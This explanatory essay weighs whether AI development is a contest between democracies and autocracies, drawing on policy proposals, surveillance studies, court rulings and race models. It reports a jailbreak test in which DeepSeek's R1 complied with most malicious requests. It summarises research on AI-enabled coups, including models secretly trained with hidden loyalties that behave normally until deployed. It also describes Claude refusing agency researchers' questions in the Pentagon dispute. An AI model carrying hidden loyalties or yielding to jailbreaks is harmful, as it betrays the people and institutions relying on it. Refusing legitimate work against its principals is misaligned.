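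A strategy to protect democracy includes limits on a democratic government's own use of AI, which someone who wants only dominance has no particular reason to accept. Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He would require similar safeguards of every coalition member.

Finally, many countries can share in writing rules, which is not true of dominance. Amodei would gradually admit less democratic countries that met the coalition's standards, and hopes the whole world will eventually join. In September 2026, alarmed by how fast AI was improving, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of development and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Trump called the case for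 a slowdown a "hoax".

### How does China describe AI governance?

China's government rejects the division into democracies and autocracies. It calls its own system a democracy, and in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative it opposed "drawing ideological lines" to keep other countries from developing AI. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for open-source technology, an important role for the United Nations, and help for developing countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice". He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. Beijing sees American chip controls as doing both.

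Xi also promised that over five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. The day before his speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

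The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that Brazil is also a founder. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so the founders are not all autocracies. Kendra Schaefer, one of five specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks WAICO may appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following other countries' rules. She also sees it as a way to get them to adopt Chinese technology, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground.

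American critics doubt that the openness is sincere. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Beijing has so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. One safety benchmark, from a think tank under a Chinese ministry, tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. If other countries copied such standards, Chinese companies would find it easier to sell there and American companies would find it harder. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina specialist, tests China's promise to respect other cultures against the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

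Chinese officials also use the language of rivalry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called AI "the main battlefield" of global competition in science and technology, according to The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*. Xi spoke in Washington in September of a race in which the two countries keep catching up with each other, rather than a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. The *Global Times*, a party newspaper, dismissed Amodei's pacing proposal as a "Cold War script" for widening the American lead and then negotiating from strength. The newspaper has a point about the order, since Anthropic's *2028* says openly that safety talks with China will go best while the American advantage is large.

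### What do people outside the two powers object to?

Many writers elsewhere object that both accounts leave the important decisions to Washington and Beijing. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writes from an American university but on behalf of the billions who live in neither country. He argues that schools and hospitals around the world are adopting AI while people elsewhere decide which languages it supports and whose values it reflects. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises his evidence. Countries other than the United States and China have about four-fifths of the world's people but have received only 18 percent of new AI computing capacity since 2022. Three-quarters of the researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked for American or Chinese employers.

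India is harder to place in a contest between democracies and autocracies. It might be expected to side with the other democracies, since it is one itself and has a border dispute with China. But a former Indian ambassador to Beijing, writing in The Indian Express, endorses neither side. He wants Chinese models kept out of government systems and expects India to stay out of WAICO, which he thinks serves Chinese interests. He also warns against depending on American AI, because the United States briefly cut off foreign access to its top models in June 2026.

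He worries more that the United States and China will write the rules together. He compares this to nuclear weapons, where the leading powers' efforts to reduce risk became the basis for controls that discriminated against everyone else. India, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, spent decades under such restrictions. He therefore wants India to support any agreement that makes AI safer, but to insist on multilateral rules and a place in the AI incident-reporting system that Washington has proposed to Beijing. A coalition of democracies would meet this objection only if India helped write its standards.

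### Who gains from each version?

Nearly everyone who promotes a version of the idea that AI is a contest between democracies and autocracies has something to gain from it. This is a reason to check their evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong.

The NSCAI is an early example. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its *Final Report Executive Summary* lists among its members Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. The commission recommended that the Pentagon work more closely with commercial AI providers and increase its AI spending fivefold. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google later shared the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. As the obvious candidates, they would probably have won it anyway, but the case for spending more came partly from people whose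 companies stood to receive the money.

Defence contractors and investors have gained too. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and in January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

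AI developers and chip companies cite the same national interest to support opposite policies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls that would deprive them of chips. OpenAI needs data centres, and in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Altman proposed public-private partnerships that would "equip U.S. firms with the computing power" to expand access to AI. Nvidia wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. He argues that America leads when the world's developers build on American chips, and that a ban sends customers to Huawei. Each company favours the policy that would help its business, but that doesn't show which of them is right.

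Other companies use the contest to argue against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says that describing AI as a contest suits technology firms that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who want a simple message for voters. His main example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The US House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

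People are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest, but they do so less often than it seems. Although Anthropic earns its money from better models, Amodei's call to slow AI development may not go against its interest. He writes that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage, because competitors would slow down too. His promise to give outside evaluators continuous access to Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity, because the company made it without waiting for its rivals.

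The critics have interests and backers too. Abiri teaches at Peking University. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that Transformer says shaped Biden's China policy.

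## Does it matter whether a democracy or an autocracy leads in AI?

People who profit from the contest may still be right that democracies should win it. Their main reasons are that an autocracy could build dangerous systems carelessly and could use AI to control its own population, coerce other countries and spread its political norms. Autocracies may well do all of these things, but that is a reason for democracies to lead only if their lead would prevent or limit the harm. The argument also assumes that democracies would restrain their own use of AI.

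### Repression without soldiers and police

To control a population by force, a ruler needs people to read letters, make arrests and, if ordered, shoot. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces sent to stop them did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may end this dependence on human enforcers. Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken that check too, because a state that lives off automated industry has less reason to keep its citizens content, as in some oil states.

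The best evidence so far concerns facial recognition in China. For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* compares the contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and finds that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest.

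It is harder to show that the technology works. The most restless places buy the most of it, so a simple comparison could make it look useless. The researchers got round this problem by using the weather. They first identified the weather conditions that made local unrest more likely, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their result was:

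unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × (W × A) + other factors

W is how far the weather favours unrest, and A is how much facial recognition the local police have bought compared with the average. W, A and unrest are all in standard deviations, a measure of typical variation. One extra unit of W raises unrest by 0.92 where the police have an average amount of facial recognition (A = 0), but by only 0.69, a quarter less, where they have one standard deviation more (A = 1). The margin of error for this reduction is wide, from almost nothing to about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better local government.

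The study also gives some support to the argument about enforcers, although the changes it found are still far from a police force without people. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs, where officers can study what the software finds.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and therefore almost 40 percent of the contracts in Xinjiang, where the authorities have used surveillance against the Uyghur minority on a huge scale. Their data end before the spread of language models, which could be used to read everybody's messages as well as recognise faces.

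China would not need to lead in AI to do that. Suppose its government had a language model assess each of 1.4 billion people ten times a day, and each assessment took as much computation as one chatbot reply. About 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this while running at a tenth of their peak speed. That is roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in November, or about 4 percent of China's compute. A wider American lead might make the system more expensive and less accurate, or delay it by some months, but it would not protect people in China from it.

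### Does China export repression?

A democratic lead might do more for people in other countries, whose governments buy much of their surveillance technology abroad. Chinese police contracts help companies become exporters of this technology. Two years after winning its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a facial-recognition company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably partly because the companies get access to police video, which they can use to train their software.

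In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) then looked at the buyers of surveillance AI. Using company announcements and news reports, they found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. The table shows how many deals the average country among the 100 largest economies made with Chinese and American firms.

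| Buyer | Deals with Chinese firms | Deals with American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

American firms sold mostly to democracies partly because democracies tend to be richer. Once the researchers allowed for income and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, American sales showed no political tilt. Chinese sales tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points, though the true figure could be from 2 to 42. American companies may be less willing to announce deals with autocracies, but the results were similar when the researchers left the United States out of the comparison.

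Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. This does not prove that the technology caused the deterioration, since a government that is already cracking down has reason to buy surveillance tools. In mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI, the researchers found no decline in the quality of elections. The buyer's own courts, press and elections seem to matter at least as much as which country supplies the technology.

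These exports grew while American companies led in most AI research. Buyers needed affordable cameras, adequate software and a willing seller, none of which required a frontier model. A democratic lead would shrink the trade only if democratic countries also offered a competitive alternative and refused to sell it for repression.

### Would an autocracy with the lead threaten other countries?

An autocracy with much better AI might break into other countries' networks at will, or threaten them with weapons they could not counter. China's claims to Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and the military pressure it uses to support them, are better evidence of danger to its neighbours than its conduct in Xinjiang. Many people infer that China would use AI this way from how its government treats its own citizens, but a regime can be brutal at home and still cautious abroad, as China's avoidance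 of major wars since 1979 suggests.

Research on regime type and war supports the claim that democracies very rarely fight each other, which is narrower than what politicians usually claim. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) that, to explain this pattern away, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries. But democracies do fight autocracies, and sometimes start the war, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003.

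This research gives no reason to think an American lead would make war between the United States and China less likely, because one is a democracy and the other an autocracy whichever leads. Other democracies have better grounds for preferring an American lead. Taiwan and Japan, for example, have more to fear from a Chinese one.

Autocracies also differ from each other. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks finds that autocracies whose leaders answer to a civilian elite start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while military regimes and personal dictatorships are more aggressive. For decades after Mao, China was largely in the first group, because senior party figures could restrain or remove a leader. Xi Jinping has weakened this check, most visibly by abolishing the presidential term limit in 2018. That trend is worrying, but it is a change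 in one country's leadership and a poor reason to fear every autocracy equally.

Democracies also coerce other countries, and coercion does not have to involve war. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic pressure to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a democracy and a NATO ally. A country with a large lead in AI would have more ways to apply such pressure. The aggression argument is therefore strong for countries that China already threatens, but weaker for countries that mainly want to avoid coercion by any great power.

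### Are Chinese developers more careless about safety?

Secrecy can turn a known fault into a disaster. Soviet specialists learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl had reactors of that type, but its operators did not know about the fault when they shut one down in April 1986 and it exploded. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The design fault was not fully recognized internationally until 1992.

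Democratic institutions can ignore warnings too. Three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after managers overruled engineers worried about its rubber seals. A presidential commission held televised hearings and published the cause within five months. Democracies may be no better than autocracies at preventing a first accident, but they are usually better at finding out why it happened, which helps prevent another.

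Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also cites a test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. In an independent assessment from April 2026, Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer CBRN-related requests than American models did.

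The gap in the jailbreak test is too large to dismiss. CAISI is part of a government that promotes American AI abroad, but its result is easy to check because anyone can download the model. The weakness is also more serious than it would be in a closed model, because DeepSeek cannot fix the copies other people already have.

The count of three in 13 is weaker evidence, because Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for American companies and a company can run tests without publishing the results. Chinese practice was also changing. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of Chinese and American models that covered biological, chemical and cyber risks.

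China also regulates chatbots more tightly than one might infer from these numbers. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. American federal law required nothing similar at the time. A 2024 Chinese standard requires models to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. But much of the standard concerns political content, so a model can meet it and still help someone write malware.

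Differences between companies may matter as much as differences between countries. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight developers on safety. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, but America's xAI and Meta got a D, the same grade as China's DeepSeek and Z.ai. These grades are partly subjective and favour companies that publish a lot.

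American developers keep secrets too. Outsiders generally cannot test the models that Anthropic and OpenAI use internally for months before release. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until August. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice within days of a report by the news site Vox. China has whistleblowers and some investigative journalists, but a reporter there who embarrassed a company the state considered strategic would take a far greater risk than an American reporter.

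On current evidence, the leading American developers are more careful than the leading Chinese ones to avoid helping users do harm. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to democracy, because the American companies also have more money and mostly keep control of their models. Supporters of a democratic lead also say it would allow more time for safety work, but this depends on how the leader uses the time.

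### How would political values travel with AI?

Anthropic expects that if American companies lead, the most capable models will reflect democratic values and make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. For this to happen, there must be some way for those values to pass from a company's home country to a user in Nairobi or Jakarta.

The model itself can do some of this. The American test that included R1-0528 found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. A student who asks such a model about Taiwan may get Beijing's answer without realising it. But users can retrain a model that they can download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. A dictator could likewise retrain an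 American open model to avoid questions the original answered.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can write rules against political surveillance, look for customers who break them and close their accounts. It loses some of that control if it sells the whole system to a foreign government, and nearly all of it if the government gets a copy of the model. Countries that want sovereign AI are trying to escape this kind of foreign control. A democratic supplier therefore has to choose between enforcing its values and giving customers the independence many of them want.

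A technology does not necessarily spread the political values of the country that invented it, as the history of the internet shows. Americans developed much of the internet and expected it to weaken censorship. In 2000 President Clinton compared Chinese efforts to control it to nailing jelly to a wall. China nevertheless built the world's most extensive system of internet censorship, partly with equipment from American companies. Technical standards, terms of service and export conditions can spread norms, but someone has to write and enforce them, which requires a government willing to accept limits on its own use of AI.

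### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of that willingness came in 2026. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits conflicted with the "any lawful use" term in Pete Hegseth's January strategy. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the term, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th. Two days later the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly still using Claude.

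On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Officials ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The declaration also allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that this could have cost the company billions in revenue. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

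Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law at issue in California covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers risks from "any person". The Washington majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, concluding that the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

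The judges in Washington could rule against Anthropic without finding that it meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The department feared that soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic was challenging the ruling, which left the department free to exclude its products in the meantime.

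The government has a reasonable argument for making these decisions itself. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit because the law permits a great deal. American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, welcomes Lin's ruling but argues that Congress has neglected its duty to protect privacy and left Americans relying on the "whims of private companies".

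Still, a company openly refused its own defence ministry, criticised it in the press and won a case against it. That would be almost unthinkable in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. The dispute is real evidence of democratic checks, but the disputed limits came from the company's contract, and the government was able to penalise the company for keeping them. The surveillance limit also protected only Americans, so it gave most of the world no reason to prefer an American lead.

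### Could AI help a small group seize power in a democracy?

Democracies also depend on people who can refuse orders, and AI-controlled forces might not hesitate as human soldiers sometimes do. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers hesitated, and within hours lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave some of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

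In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a few people take over a country. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company might secretly train models to serve one person but behave normally until the armed forces have adopted them. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The paper recommends that governments and companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share the most powerful systems among several institutions.

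These measures can conflict with the aim of staying ahead. A single secret project with most of a country's chips might be the fastest route to a lead, but it would give a few people the sole access that the paper warns about. A model must also be able to refuse orders if it is to refuse to help with a coup, but in the Pentagon case the appeals court accepted that the possibility of refusal could make a model a security risk. A government could in principle require models to follow lawful orders reliably and refuse unlawful ones. But a president attempting a coup would call the orders lawful, so the government would have to settle in advance who decides whether an order is lawful.

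The argument that AI could free a dictator from dependence on soldiers is more speculative than the one about surveillance, which data already support. Today's AI could not replace an army, and a coup would probably still need human accomplices for years. But if AI can remove that dependence, it can also remove it for an elected leader who wants to become a dictator.

### How democratic are the countries involved?

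V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to score features of each country's political system, usually with at least five experts per feature. It combines the scores into indices from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. The table gives the 2025 scores from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

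| Country | Role in AI | Score | Rank of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | 0.77 | 18 |
| South Korea | Memory chips | 0.74 | 22 |
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | 0.70 | 29 |
| United States | Chip design, frontier models | 0.57 | 51 |
| India | Large market | 0.26 | 105 |
| United Arab Emirates | American partner | 0.08 | 155 |
| Saudi Arabia | American partner | 0.05 | 167 |
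| China | Frontier models, chips | 0.04 | 171 |

V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, by far the country's largest drop in data that go back to 1789. Only 36 of more than 25,000 annual scores worldwide were down by more from the previous year. V-Dem puts the likely range for the new score at 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the previous year's score.

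Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) describes a milder decline in the United States than Nord and colleagues do, who say the country is no longer a liberal democracy. The American think tank still rates the United States as Free, with 81 points out of 100, three fewer than a year earlier and the lowest since its current scale began in 2002. It gives China 9 points. In a commentary printed in Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated and the lines between its categories arbitrary, though they agree that the American decline was the year's "big story".

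By either measure, the United States remains far more democratic than China. But the US decline was concentrated in the institutions that would restrain a government's use of AI. Some of the largest falls in V-Dem's expert scores were for Congress's willingness to investigate the executive, for other oversight bodies and for media freedom. The scores for elections barely changed, but V-Dem reassesses some aspects of elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores for those aspects still describe the 2024 vote.

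The case for American leadership depends on the country still being a healthy democracy when the most powerful AI systems arrive. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but the American democracy score fell by almost a quarter in 12 months. The Gulf monarchies that host American data centres score nearly as low as China, which makes it hard to describe the American side as a coalition of democracies.

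## Does treating AI as a contest make it more dangerous?

Extra time for safety work helps only if the leader can use it without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would let the leading developers spend some months making a dangerous system safe without a careless rival overtaking them. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, and the United States could then negotiate safety rules for everyone from a position of strength.

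Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Aschenbrenner and argue the opposite. In their account, an American attempt to get far ahead alarms China, which speeds up. American officials then cite China's speed as a reason to drop safety rules, and both sides end up with less time to be careful. The United States might lose the race or provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of AI far more intelligent than people.

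Both stories could be partly true, since a lead can provide time but trying to get one uses up time. A simple mathematical model helps show which effect would be larger.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each can gain speed by giving up safety. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
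- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The value of e therefore measures how much a team minds a rival winning, from not at all when e is 0 to as much as a disaster when e is 1.

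Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If the follower holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the follower values at s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as holding back is worth at least as much, and the two are equal when

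s − Δ = s(1 − e), or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, which is the highest level it can choose without losing the race. If the lead is larger than enmity, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 60 percent. If a policy doubled both the lead and enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

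The formula can therefore represent both Aschenbrenner's argument, which is about Δ, and his critics' argument, which is largely about e. Whether seeking a lead makes AI safer depends on whether Δ or e grows faster.

The next table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to give the average chance of disaster when µ = 1, for three assumptions about what the teams know.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
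|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in all these cases. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up nearly all its precautions, whereas teams that don't know who is ahead choose an intermediate level of precaution. But if teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well can reduce the risk when enmity is moderate (second row).

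In the model, only the lead over the nearest competitor matters. For an American AI company, that competitor is usually another American company. OpenAI could be seven months ahead of every Chinese developer and still feel unable to delay a new AI system by a month, because Anthropic would release one first. A national lead gives companies time to be careful only if they agree to use it that way or their government makes them.

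These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with one finish line and one winner, in which safety work always slows a team down and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, and some safety work makes a model more useful, because customers don't want one that ignores instructions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also treat enmity as fixed, although politicians and company heads can raise it by describing a rival's success as a catastrophe. They may be right to do so if a Chinese lead really would be that bad, but otherwise they make the race more dangerous without good reason.

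### The security dilemma and the missile gap

Two rival states can end up in an arms race even though neither wants to attack. One arms to protect itself, and the other, unsure of its intentions, arms too, which leaves both less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

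AI probably meets the second condition. A country can use the same data centre to find flaws in its own software or in a rival's, and satellite photographs do not show which it is doing. As Rendall and colleagues point out, governments also cannot count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, so two rivals may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Each might enter a crisis expecting to win. It is less clear that AI favours attack. Some analysts fear that it could help an attacker find hidden submarines and so destroy a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent attacker. But even if he is right, a government that fears a first strike may be quicker to use its own weapons.

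The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how badly a government can misjudge a rival. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think there were four, at a time when the United States already had several dozen.

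Kennedy's government expanded the American force anyway, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and came close to starting a nuclear war. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It would have built many of them anyway, but the American expansion gave it another reason.

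The comparison with AI is imperfect because hardly anyone claims that the United States is behind China in frontier models, and outsiders can download and test the leading Chinese models. A mistake today would more likely be about China's aims than its strength. Governments can also underestimate a rival. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

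### Can talk of a race start one?

Critics often argue that treating AI as a contest is self-fulfilling. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge set out this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, running one and somebody winning it. Talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments less willing to share safety research and companies more willing to cut corners. A real race adds the risk of conflict, and a victory could leave one group with too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed that governments describe AI as a shared project instead.

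In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, compare the technology companies that repeat the story to earlier lobbies that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. They think China may not be racing yet but could feel forced to start if the story takes hold.

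Critics then argue that rivalry weakens regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. He argues that this belief holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and speed without rules makes a country safer.

He has good reason to doubt that a lead lasts. He cites tests on which the American advantage fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures exaggerate how close China is, but even a lead of about seven months is short compared with how long a law stays in force. His evidence that good rules can help innovation comes largely from other industries, especially from environmental regulation, so it is weaker for AI. His third argument is that dropping safeguards would make it easier for others to spread disinformation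 and build biological weapons, and would later leave governments without the means to control far more powerful AI. That seems right for dangers that do not depend on which country is ahead, since a terrorist could misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

How much a rule slows developers down depends on whether it stops research or only delays releases. Suppose the US government required a month of testing before each release. If researchers worked on the next model in the meantime, every American release would come a month later than it otherwise would, and a seven-month lead over China in released models would shrink to six. The requirement would not shrink the lead further with later models. A rule that also stopped research during each month of testing would take another month off the lead with every model. People who warn that regulation would hand the race to China often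 don't distinguish between these two kinds of rule.

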